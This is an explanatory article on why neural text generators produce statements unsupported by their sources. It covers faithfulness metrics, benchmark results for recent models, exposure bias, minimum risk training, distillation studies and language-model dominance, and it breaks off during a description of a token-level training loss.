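# Why text generators depart from their sources, and which fixes hold up

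## What faithfulness to a source means and how it is measured

A conditional generator is a program that writes text from a given source, for example by summarizing an article, describing a table in a sentence or translating a document. Since the mid-2010s, most new ones have been neural networks. Their output usually reads well but often contains statements that the source does not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and call a text without them faithful. The harm a hallucination does depends on how the text is used. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of summaries of patient records, where an invented detail could endanger the patient.

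Researchers disagree about why text generators depart from their sources. Some blame the way the networks learn, or their tendency to follow common word patterns. Others blame poor use of the source, or training examples that are themselves unfaithful. Researchers have also proposed many fixes, and judging them takes some knowledge of how a generator works and what a faithfulness score measures.

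### How a conditional generator works

The generator writes one word at a time. (Strictly it writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source x and the prefix, meaning the words of the output so far. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the step probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

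Training needs pairs of a source and a reference, which is a target text usually written by a person. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the network's parameters to make the references as probable as possible. In practice, it minimizes the sum of −log p over the words of each reference, where p is the probability the network assigns to a word. At every position, the network receives the earlier words of the reference, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and it makes training fast because modern networks can process all positions of a reference at once. When the generator is in use, there is no reference, so it receives the words it has already generated instead.

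Most current systems begin as general language models pretrained at length on web text and books. Developers then continue training them with maximum likelihood on source-reference pairs for the specific task, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

The training objective scores how well the network predicts the words of the reference and has no term for whether the source supports them. The network therefore learns to use the source only as far as it helps predict the reference.

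A decoding rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step and picks the best complete one. Suppose the first word could be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an output with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Beam search with k = 2 also keeps B and finds an output with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Many systems instead draw each word at random according to its probability. None of these rules separately checks the output against the source.

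Two model designs matter for the evidence, encoder-decoder and decoder-only. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns the source into a series of vectors and the decoder writes the text. At every step the decoder draws on the source through cross-attention, a weighted average of the source vectors, and on the prefix through a separate set of weights. BART and T5, which are widely used in summarization research, have this design. Most of today's large language models are decoder-only. They take in the source, any instructions and the prefix as one long sequence, and a single attention mechanism covers all of it, so nothing in the architecture separates the source from the model's own earlier words.

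### Faithful, factual and two kinds of hallucination

A text is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a one-row table about a patient: age 45, male, persistent cough, diagnosis pneumonia, treatment antibiotics. A faithful description is "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given antibiotics." Replacing "antibiotics" with "amoxicillin" leaves the sentence plausible, since doctors often prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, and it may even be true of this patient. But the table doesn't name the drug, so the new sentence is unfaithful.

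Both words are likely to follow a prefix ending in "due to pneumonia is given" in ordinary medical prose, and only the source favors one over the other.

A text can also be faithful to its source but false. If a clerk typed 54 instead of 45 in the source, a faithful generator will repeat the 54, and writing the correct number would count as unfaithful.

Answers in products can also be accurate without being faithful to their sources. Oumi, an AI company, tested AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google places above its search results, and found about nine in ten accurate. According to The Decoder, 37 percent of the correct answers lacked full support in the pages they linked to when the feature used Gemini 2. That share rose to 56 percent with Gemini 3, even though accuracy had improved.

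An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. "Amoxicillin" is extrinsic, and a wrong age would be intrinsic. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a basketball data table shows the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. A generated report that gives their record as 18-4 makes an intrinsic error. Adding that Houston "has won two straight games" is an extrinsic error, because the table has no information about earlier games.

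Extrinsic additions can be true and useful as background, so tolerance for them varies. It is low in summarization and descriptions of data, and higher in open-ended chat, where users also want an engaging partner. Researchers also use the terms differently. In machine translation, most reserve "hallucination" for output that has lost all connection with the source sentence. Some authors treat the source itself as the standard of fact and use "factuality" to mean what others call faithfulness.

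### The tasks and the datasets

Most of the research concerns two tasks. Summarization condenses a text. Data-to-text generation puts structured data, such as a table or a set of facts, into sentences. Five datasets recur:

- **XSum**: BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with a one-sentence summary that is highly abstractive, meaning that it rewords the article instead of copying from it.
- **CNN/DailyMail**: news stories from the two outlets, with their editors' bullet-point highlights as the summary, which stays much closer to the article's wording.
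- **ToTTo**: Wikipedia tables with certain cells highlighted, and one sentence that describes those cells.
- **WebNLG**: small sets of linked facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, with a text that expresses them.
- **E2E**: lists of restaurant attributes, such as name, food type and price range, with a short description.

In several of these the references themselves contain facts that the source lacks.

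### What each kind of measure computes

No standard test settles whether a text is faithful, as Duong and colleagues note, so researchers use several imperfect ones. The patient table shows how they differ.

The oldest measures count word overlap with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, computes the share of the output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from summarization, mainly measures how much of the reference the output recovers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

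If the antibiotics sentence is the reference, the unfaithful amoxicillin sentence shares 11 of the reference's 12 words and 10 of its 11 word pairs. A faithful rewording, "A man of 45 takes antibiotics because pneumonia makes him cough", shares 5 of the words and none of the pairs. The unfaithful sentence scores much higher on both measures, neither of which uses the source.

PARENT, which Dhingra and colleagues introduced in 2019 for data-to-text generation, compares the output with the table as well as the reference. Its precision part gives credit for words that occur in either one. "Amoxicillin" occurs in neither, so it lowers the sentence's score slightly. Its recall part includes how much of the table's content the output mentions. Some papers, including *SCOPE*, report only recall against the table. That score drops when the output omits an entry, but not when it adds a drug name to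 a complete description.

Entailment scores come closer to the definition of faithfulness. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the output follows from the source. The direction matters. If the source says only that a patient is on antibiotics, a good entailment model gives a low score to an output that says the patient is on amoxicillin, because the patient could be on a different antibiotic. If the source says amoxicillin and the output says antibiotics, the score should be high.

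For AlignScore, a widely used example, Zha and colleagues (2023) trained one model on data from seven kinds of language task, including entailment, question answering and fact checking. To score an output, the program splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the output into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages these. A sentence therefore needs support from only one chunk. Tables need an extra step because entailment models are designed for prose. Dušek and Kasner (2020) used templates to turn each fact into a simple sentence, then ran the entailment check in both directions to also detect facts the output had left out.

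In question-answering measures, one model writes questions about the output, such as "What treatment does the patient receive?" A second model answers each question twice, once from the output and once from the source, and the score reflects how often the two answers match. If the answer is "amoxicillin" from the output and "antibiotics" from the source, the mismatch lowers the score. Some versions also include questions about the source, to find omissions.

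More recently, researchers have used language models as judges. They give a general-purpose model the source, the output and a description of what counts as unsupported, then ask it to assess the output. This takes little preparation and works on long documents, though a judge can favor text from its own model family.

Researchers still judge automatic measures against human annotation. Annotators compare the output with the source and either mark each unsupported word, phrase or sentence or rate the whole text. Annotation is slow and expensive, so most papers report human judgments for a small sample and automatic scores for the rest.

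### How often current models depart from their sources

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Google researchers, measures faithfulness to long documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Each prompt, written by a person, combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, law and medicine, with a request that needs a long answer and an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then decide whether the answer is grounded, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The score is the average of the judges' verdicts.

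Such a rule would reward saying very little. A model could answer a request for the pros and cons of wind energy by writing that it is clean but has challenges, without making an error. The judges therefore also check whether an answer addresses the request, and they count evasive answers as failures. On 320 test responses, the two judges matched human ratings 76 and 72 percent of the time, so small gaps between models' scores are not a reliable sign of a real difference.

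In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent. GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and OpenAI's o3 36.2. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.2 first in March 2026 with 76.17 percent, which means it still failed on nearly a quarter of the prompts.

The software company Vectara maintains FaithJudge, which Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) presented in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and then writing from them.) Before FaithJudge's judge model rates a new summary of an article, it receives worked examples. These are other models' summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked and briefly explained the hallucinated passages. FaithJudge also covers data-to-text generation.

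Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) lists results for 46 models as of July 2025, each tested on 511 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6.26 percent of responses. The rate was 15.85 percent for GPT-4o and 76.32 percent for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Rates also varied widely by task. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 12.67 percent of its summaries of one set of articles, but in 51.33 percent of its descriptions of local businesses from structured data. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 4.67 percent on both of those tasks and 19.44 percent on FaithBench, a summarization set whose makers looked for cases where automatic detectors disagree.

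Vectara also runs an older, simpler leaderboard that covers only summaries and uses an automatic classifier instead of the judge. In late 2025 Vectara switched it to a new set of more than 7,700 articles, many of them longer and more technical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent.

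These scores date from 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released newer models. Still, across the leaderboards, stronger models are not reliably more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro trailed an older or smaller Gemini model on both FACTS Grounding and the summary leaderboard. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than its GPT-4.1 on both FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge.

The best figure for a product in daily use comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split these into individual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 percent lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent, and conflicted with one another on 1.4 percent. Human annotators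 rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98.

The true share may be lower, because Xu and colleagues could not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the share would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather queries also inflate the measured share, because forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited page.

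Their data also show that the score depends heavily on whether one counts claims or whole overviews. Sources supported 89 percent of the individual claims, but only 41.9 percent of the overviews had support for every claim. An all-or-nothing rule like that of FACTS Grounding would fail the other 58 percent of overviews.

In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of the cited statements, with a confidence interval from 45 to 69. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8 percent of claims in their health category, which contained only 74 overviews. Neither figure is a general rate for health questions. The later audit used longer and harder questions and a different checker. That checker was much stricter than human annotators, so the estimate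 includes a correction for it.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. They suggest that the model may answer largely from what it learned in training and use little from the retrieved pages, or that the system may write the answer first and then find matching citations. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

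## Exposure bias and the build-up of errors

One proposed cause of hallucination is teacher forcing, which gives the network only correct prefixes during training. In use, the network has to continue its own prefixes, which may contain mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias and suspect that it causes error propagation, in which one mistake makes others more likely.

If the generator writes "amoxicillin" when describing the patient table, which lists antibiotics but no particular drug, the word becomes part of the prefix. In medical prose a dose often follows the name of a drug, so "500 mg" becomes a likely continuation, although the table contains no dose. The network could avoid this by giving the table more weight than the prefix. But in training the prefix always came from the reference, so relying on it was safe, and no example contained a prefix with an error. According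 to the exposure bias hypothesis, the network therefore learned to rely on the prefix too much.

### What happens after the first mistake

Suppose a generator picks a wrong word 1 percent of the time when the previous word is correct. The chance that it writes 50 words without an error is 0.99^50, or about 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one. For 200 words the chance is 87 percent. These figures don't depend on what follows the first error, but the total number of wrong words does. The generators in this table differ only in how often they err right after a wrong word:

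| Error rate right after a wrong word | Expected wrong words in 50 | Expected wrong words in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (full recovery) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% (partial recovery) | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 100% (no recovery) | 10.9 | 114 |

Even the generator that errs half the time after a mistake soon recovers, and its errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The one that never recovers gets more than half of a 200-word text wrong.

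Some well-known arguments assume that a model cannot recover from an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts one from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which the chance that a text of n tokens is correct falls as (1−e)^n, where e is the error probability per token. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for models that attend to their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same simplification to compute how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s. The number of steps is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For s = 0.5, an accuracy of 99 percent gives 69 steps and 99.9 percent gives 693. This calculation suits an all-or-nothing rule like the one in FACTS Grounding.

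### Accumulated regret and excess error

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) bases its account of exposure bias on imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program only on situations the expert encountered. A program that learns to steer a car this way may never see how to get back from the edge of the road, because the expert never drifted there. The paper shows that teacher forcing is behavior cloning, with the prefix as the situation and the next word as the action.

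Their expert is an oracle o, an ideal writer whose word probabilities the model p should match. The first quantity is the average error per word on correct prefixes:

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix}\sim o,\; w_t\sim o}\left[\log\frac{o(w_t\mid \text{prefix})}{p(w_t\mid \text{prefix})}\right]$$

Here T is the length of the text, and the notation under the expectation means that the oracle supplies both the prefix and the next word. The error is zero if the model's probabilities equal the oracle's. Accumulated regret adds up the same error over the whole text, but on prefixes that the model wrote:

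$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix}\sim p,\; w_t\sim o}\left[\log\frac{o(w_t\mid \text{prefix})}{p(w_t\mid \text{prefix})}\right]$$

If the model did equally well on both kinds of prefix, the regret would be Tε. In the worst case, where each mistake damages everything after it, a result from imitation learning puts the limit at T²ε. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the range runs from 0.5 to 25. Excess accumulated error is the amount above the lower figure, as a percentage of it:

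$$\text{ExAccErr} = \frac{R - T\epsilon}{T\epsilon}\times 100\%$$

These definitions show why perplexity, the usual score for language models, misses the effect. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per word on text the model hasn't seen. Researchers compute it by feeding the model the correct earlier words at every position, as in training. Its logarithm therefore equals ε plus a constant, and perplexity doesn't measure what the model does after its own mistakes. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with ε but only 0.40 with regret per word.

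They tested a small GPT-2 model on completing Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the oracle. Regret grew faster than length. The excess was 61 percent with greedy decoding, 70 percent with beam search and 39 percent with ordinary sampling. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more probable, reduced it to 25 percent. Since the decoding rule doesn't change ε, these differences come from the prefixes. Greedy decoding and beam search also produced far more repetition.

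Errors did build up, but the measured values are much closer to no accumulation than to the worst case, which for 500 tokens would be an excess of about 50,000 percent. Like the model, the stand-in oracle was trained on correct text, so its probabilities may be unreliable on the strange prefixes where the model goes wrong. The task also has no source, so the experiment measures a decline in the text's quality, not in its faithfulness.

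### Training on the model's own words

The obvious remedy is to feed the network its own output during training. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, randomly replaces some reference words in the prefix with the model's own predictions, more often as training goes on. It gave promising results in tasks such as image captioning.

Scheduled sampling still trains the model to predict the next word of the reference, which may not fit the words the model has generated. If the reference begins "He takes antibiotics" and the model's own first word is "Antibiotics", the model is trained to continue with "takes". *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) repeats Ferenc Huszár's objection that the method departs from maximum likelihood, which requires the prefix and the next word to come from the same text.

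Minimum risk training avoids this problem by scoring whole outputs. For each source x, the model generates several candidate outputs, and a loss Δ measures how far each candidate ỹ falls short of the reference y. Training then minimizes the average loss, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x)} \tilde P(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

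S(x) is the set of candidates, and P̃ is the model's probability for each candidate, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If three of four candidates are reasonable and the fourth is unrelated to the source, the fourth has a loss near 1, and the model can lower its risk by shifting probability to the others. The model writes every prefix used in this training.

### Hallucination outside the training domain

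Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used minimum risk training to test whether exposure bias causes hallucination. They trained German-English translation models on medical text, then tested them on more medical text as well as IT text, legal text, the Koran and film subtitles. The baseline models used only maximum likelihood training. Others followed it with minimum risk training, using four candidates per sentence and 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score as the loss.

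Two native German speakers rated the translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a baseline model translated the subtitle "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", while the version with minimum risk training produced "We have found it."

Baseline models hallucinated in 1 to 2 percent of medical sentences, but in 33 to 35 percent of sentences from the other domains. The lower figure in each range belongs to models with label smoothing, a common technique that discourages extreme confidence by reserving a little probability for words other than the reference word. For those models, the rates outside the medical domain were:

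| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| With minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Without label smoothing, minimum risk training cut the rate from 35 to 29 percent at beam size 4. Both reductions at that size were statistically significant, with 500 sentences per system. The differences at the other beam sizes were all in the same direction but are less certain, because those tests used only 200 sentences per system.

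To see how the baseline goes wrong, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities it gave to the correct translation of a source and to a distractor, a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set. For sources outside the medical domain, the baseline gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave similar probabilities to the words of both. Once such a model has started an unrelated sentence, the later probabilities do little to prevent it from finishing that sentence. After minimum risk training, the words of the correct translation remained more probable throughout.

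The test also explains why hallucinations became more common with a wider beam. An unrelated sentence starts with a low probability, so a narrow beam drops it, but a beam of 50 may keep it. Its later words are as probable as those of the correct translation, so it can end up with the highest total. On medical sources, the correct translation has a much larger lead in the first few words, so a hallucination rarely stays in the beam.

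This is good evidence that the baseline gives too little weight to the source once a translation is under way. It is weaker evidence that exposure bias is the reason, because minimum risk training changes two things at once. It trains the model on its own prefixes, but it also introduces a new objective, word overlap with the reference over the whole sentence. A hallucination shares few words with the reference, so it would score badly under that objective even if exposure bias played no part. Even with the mismatch between training and use removed, 24 to 33 percent of the translations outside the medical domain were still hallucinations, depending on beam size and label smoothing.

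### How much of a prediction comes from the source

Wang and Sennrich inferred reliance on the prefix from probabilities, while Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured it inside the network in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted word and distributes it backward through the layers. In the simplest layers, each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron's positive total, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance.

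The total stays the same at every layer, which Voita and colleagues call the conservation principle. At the end, every token in the source and the prefix has a share, and the shares can be added up:

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Here R_t is a share of relevance at word t, not the regret of the earlier formulas. The first word depends entirely on the source, since there is no prefix yet. The source contribution then falls as the translation gets longer. Some of this decline is natural, because later words must fit grammatically with more preceding text.

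To test for over-reliance on the prefix, Voita and colleagues gave an English-French model the beginning of a fluent French sentence unrelated to the source. The source contribution dropped sharply at all positions, even when the prefix was only one token long. A model that gave the source enough weight would still have drawn on it heavily.

They then compared training methods. The model with minimum risk training had the highest source contribution on unrelated prefixes, which fits the results of Wang and Sennrich. A second comparison used word dropout, which replaced 10 percent of the tokens with random ones during training. Dropout on the target side raised the source contribution, because it corrupts the prefix and the network learns to rely on it less. Dropout on the source side makes the source less reliable, and it lowered the source contribution on unrelated prefixes.

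Comparing the two kinds of dropout tests the exposure bias hypothesis more cleanly than minimum risk training does, because both add the same amount of noise and both still train the model to predict the reference by maximum likelihood. They had opposite effects, which suggests that networks give weight to whichever input was dependable in training, as the hypothesis assumes. But Voita and colleagues measured the source contribution and didn't count hallucinations, and a model can draw heavily on the source and still translate it wrongly.

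### The sceptics' case

Several researchers doubt that exposure bias does much harm. Schmidt points out that training on correct prefixes follows from maximum likelihood. The probability of a whole text is the product of its step probabilities, so training each step on a correct prefix also trains the distribution the model generates from. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would write prefixes just like those in its training data. In his view, exposure bias is therefore a failure to generalize from limited data. He adds that earlier output words matter less in tasks such as translation, where the source is always available.

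He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tried to measure the harm from exposure bias directly. They gave a language model the start of a Wikipedia article followed by 20 to 60 more words, either from the real article or from the model itself. The model then wrote the next 20 words. If errors build up, the model should write better after real text than after its own, and the gap should widen as the added text gets longer. On automatic measures, the advantage of real text was about 1 percent or less and did not grow with length. Human raters gave almost equal marks for quality, for example 3.61 and 3.59 out of 5 after 60 words.

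Damaged prefixes did more harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real text, the BLEU score of the continuation fell by 6 to 10 percent. But the drop shrank as the model wrote further past the shuffled part, an effect they call self-recovery.

The second half of a machine translation is usually less accurate than the first, which others had attributed to accumulated errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* by training models that write the sentence backward, from its last word to its first. If accumulated errors were the main cause, the left half of the sentence should now be less accurate, because these models write it last. It was still more accurate for translation into English, German and Chinese. For Japanese, the right half was more accurate whichever direction the model wrote in. Wu and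 colleagues attribute the difference to grammar, since English tends to put the main part of a phrase first and Japanese tends to put it last.

They did find some error propagation. Accuracy rose when they fed the models the correct earlier words during translation, and more so in the half written second. For English to Chinese, the gain was 1.7 BLEU points in the first half written and 2.6 in the second. These gains probably overstate the effect of errors, because correct prefixes also steer the model toward the reference's wording, which BLEU rewards.

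### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments tested. He et al. and Wu et al. used test data much like the training data. In that setting, Wang and Sennrich found no consistent benefit from minimum risk training. It raised the BLEU score from 34.7 to 35.2 on a separate German-English dataset, but on medical text it scored 58.8, against 58.9 for the baseline. Outside the medical domain, it raised the score from 11.2 to 12.0. This fits Schmidt's view of exposure bias as poor generalization, since the mismatch seems to do the most damage on unfamiliar material, where the model makes more early mistakes and has learned less about how to use the source.

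Self-recovery also means less when the model has a source to follow. He and colleagues counted their model as recovered if it was writing normal English again. A translation model that returns to fluent text on the wrong subject has not recovered, and is hallucinating by Wang and Sennrich's definition. The low source contribution after a single unrelated token suggests that it is harder to return to the source's content than to fluent text.

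The decoding method also matters. Arora and colleagues found an excess error of 39 percent with plain sampling, 61 percent with greedy decoding and 70 percent with beam search. The experiments by He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling, whereas translation and summarization systems have often used beam search.

The 33 percent hallucination rate is not realistic for current systems. Wang and Sennrich trained their models on only one kind of text, while large language models learn from far more varied text. Voita and colleagues also found that the source contribution rose as they increased the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs.

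But mistakes in the prefix can still mislead large models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured whether the model added the correct number to the previous total at turn 100, even if that total was wrong. Models were less accurate when the history contained more errors. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, but models that reason in writing before they answer were unaffected.

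Errors may build up because models learn from ordinary text that a passage full of mistakes often contains more of them further on. A model would then follow its own mistakes with more, as its training data would lead one to expect, and this would not be exposure bias in the strict sense.

### On-policy distillation

Exposure bias has also become a practical concern in distillation, where a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In off-policy distillation, the student trains on texts that the teacher or a person wrote, which is again teacher forcing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. Because the target then depends on what the student wrote, this method avoids the mismatch that spoiled scheduled sampling. Reinforcement learning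 also trains a model on its own outputs, but often with a single score for the whole text.

Excess accumulated error is easy to compute when a teacher model takes the place of the oracle. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of distilling GPT-2. Standard off-policy distillation gave the smallest student an average ROUGE-L of 17.2 on five sets of instructions. Three on-policy methods, which train on the student's own text, scored 17.5, 17.9 and 21.3. The paper's own off-policy method, which also matches the inner layers of the two models, reached 21.1 and had less excess error than standard distillation. On-policy training therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, and a large gain is possible without it.

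*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, adds up the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, first on correct prefixes and then on the student's own. The total was higher on the student's own prefixes, and the gap between the two totals widened with length. That gap would widen even if the extra error per token stayed constant, so this result alone doesn't show that mistakes compound.

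Per-token measurements show the opposite trend. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) finds the largest differences between student and teacher near the start of the student's text, and suggests that small models are worse at planning a solution than at carrying it out. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. But close agreement later in the text doesn't show that the text is right, because the teacher predicts each token from the student's prefix and may just be continuing the student's line of argument.

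Zu and colleagues tested this on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On their own, the student solved 73.8 percent and the teacher 85.8 percent. When the teacher continued solutions that the student had begun, its accuracy fell, and fell further the more the student had written. The student did better the more of the teacher's solution it received. Some change is inevitable, since a nearly complete solution leaves little to decide. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, and reports that the teacher's accuracy drops markedly as the teacher receives more of an incorrect attempt.

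A teacher model has seen few prefixes as poor as its student's, so its advice becomes less reliable where the student needs it most. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They also found that as texts grew longer, each model's predictions on student-written text moved further from its predictions on teacher-written text. This second result is harder to interpret, because the next words differ between two solutions even when both are correct.

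The proposed fixes limit how far the teacher has to follow a bad prefix, or prepare it to do so:

- Zu and colleagues train only on the first 20 percent of each student text. Together with a new loss function, this raised average scores by up to 5.3 points over standard on-policy distillation.
- *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the whole text when the student's answer is correct and only the beginning when it is wrong.
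- *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to reach correct solutions from the student's prefixes.
- *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) takes the earlier turns of a task from the teacher and lets the student write only the current one. With one teacher, this raised the student's score on a mathematics competition from 28.3 to 36.7. When the teacher was already reliable on the student's prefixes, the method did no better than ordinary on-policy distillation.

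*What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) returns to an idea similar to target-side word dropout. Its method randomly masks parts of the student's earlier reasoning during training so that the student can't depend on all of it. The paper reports substantial gains on six reasoning benchmarks.

Most of these studies score final answers to reasoning problems, not whether a summary or description stays faithful to its source. Wang and colleagues' method is still relevant because it directly trains the student to recover from mistakes. The teacher checks each step the student writes. When a step looks too unlikely, the program goes back to where the solution began to go wrong, and the teacher continues from there. The resulting training text keeps the student's mistaken steps and puts the teacher's correction after them, providing examples that teacher forcing leaves out. Average scores on reasoning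 tasks rose by about 3 percent.

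## When the decoder's language model overrides the source

Exposure bias can explain why one mistake leads to others, but not why a generator makes the first one. Language-model dominance is a proposed cause that doesn't require an earlier mistake. The generator has learned which words usually follow others, and it picks a word that is likely given the text so far, even though the source supports a different one.

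### The language model inside every generator

A language model in the narrow sense predicts the next word from the prefix alone. A conditional generator learns to do this too, because maximum likelihood training rewards every correct prediction, including those that need no source. For example, the next word after "in spite" is almost always "of", whatever the article or table contains. Most current systems also start out as general language models.

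The source-free prediction also follows from the generator's own probabilities. It is their average over all the sources that could go with the prefix, each weighted by its probability:

$$p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_x p(x \mid \text{prefix})\; p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x)$$

Suppose only two words can come next. The source supports word A, but B is the word that usually follows this prefix. In the patient example, A could be "antibiotics" and B "amoxicillin". Adding the source raises the model's probability for A from 0.05 to 0.45 and lowers its probability for B from 0.95 to 0.55. A is now nine times as probable as before, but greedy decoding still picks B, and sampling picks B more than half the time.

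Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence for A would have to be:

$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{prefix}, x)}{p(B \mid \text{prefix}, x)} = \frac{p(A \mid \text{prefix})}{p(B \mid \text{prefix})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{prefix}, A)}{p(x \mid \text{prefix}, B)}$$

The habit is the fraction 0.05/0.95, which puts the odds at 19 to 1 against A. The last fraction is the evidence, which measures how much more often this source goes with A than with B. Here it is about 15.5, which is strong but not enough to overcome odds of 19 to 1. The language model overrides the source whenever the habit outweighs the evidence, which can happen because the phrase is very common or because the source leaves the model uncertain.

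A model that picks B may have learned its training data correctly. If the training references used B in 55 percent of such cases, the problem is in the references. If they nearly always used A, the model gives the source too little weight.

### Rewarding a translation model for beating a language model

Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, built a training method on this comparison. Nobody can observe the language model inside a translation model directly, so they trained a separate one as a stand-in. It has the same decoder without the cross-attention, and it shares the translation model's word vectors and output layer. The margin of a word is the difference between the two models' probabilities:

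$$\Delta(t) = p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x) - p_{LM}(y_t \mid \text{prefix})$$

For A the margin is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, and for B it is 0.55 − 0.95 = −0.40. The signs show that the source supports A rather than B, even though B is more probable. A margin near zero can mean that the translation model is not using the source, but it is also normal for words that both models predict easily, such as the "of" after "in spite".

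Miao and colleagues compute the margin for every word of the reference during training. Their token-level objective adds a penalty to the usual maximum likelihood loss:

$$L_M = \sum_t \left(1 - p(t)\right)\,\frac{1 - \Delta(t)^5}{2}$$

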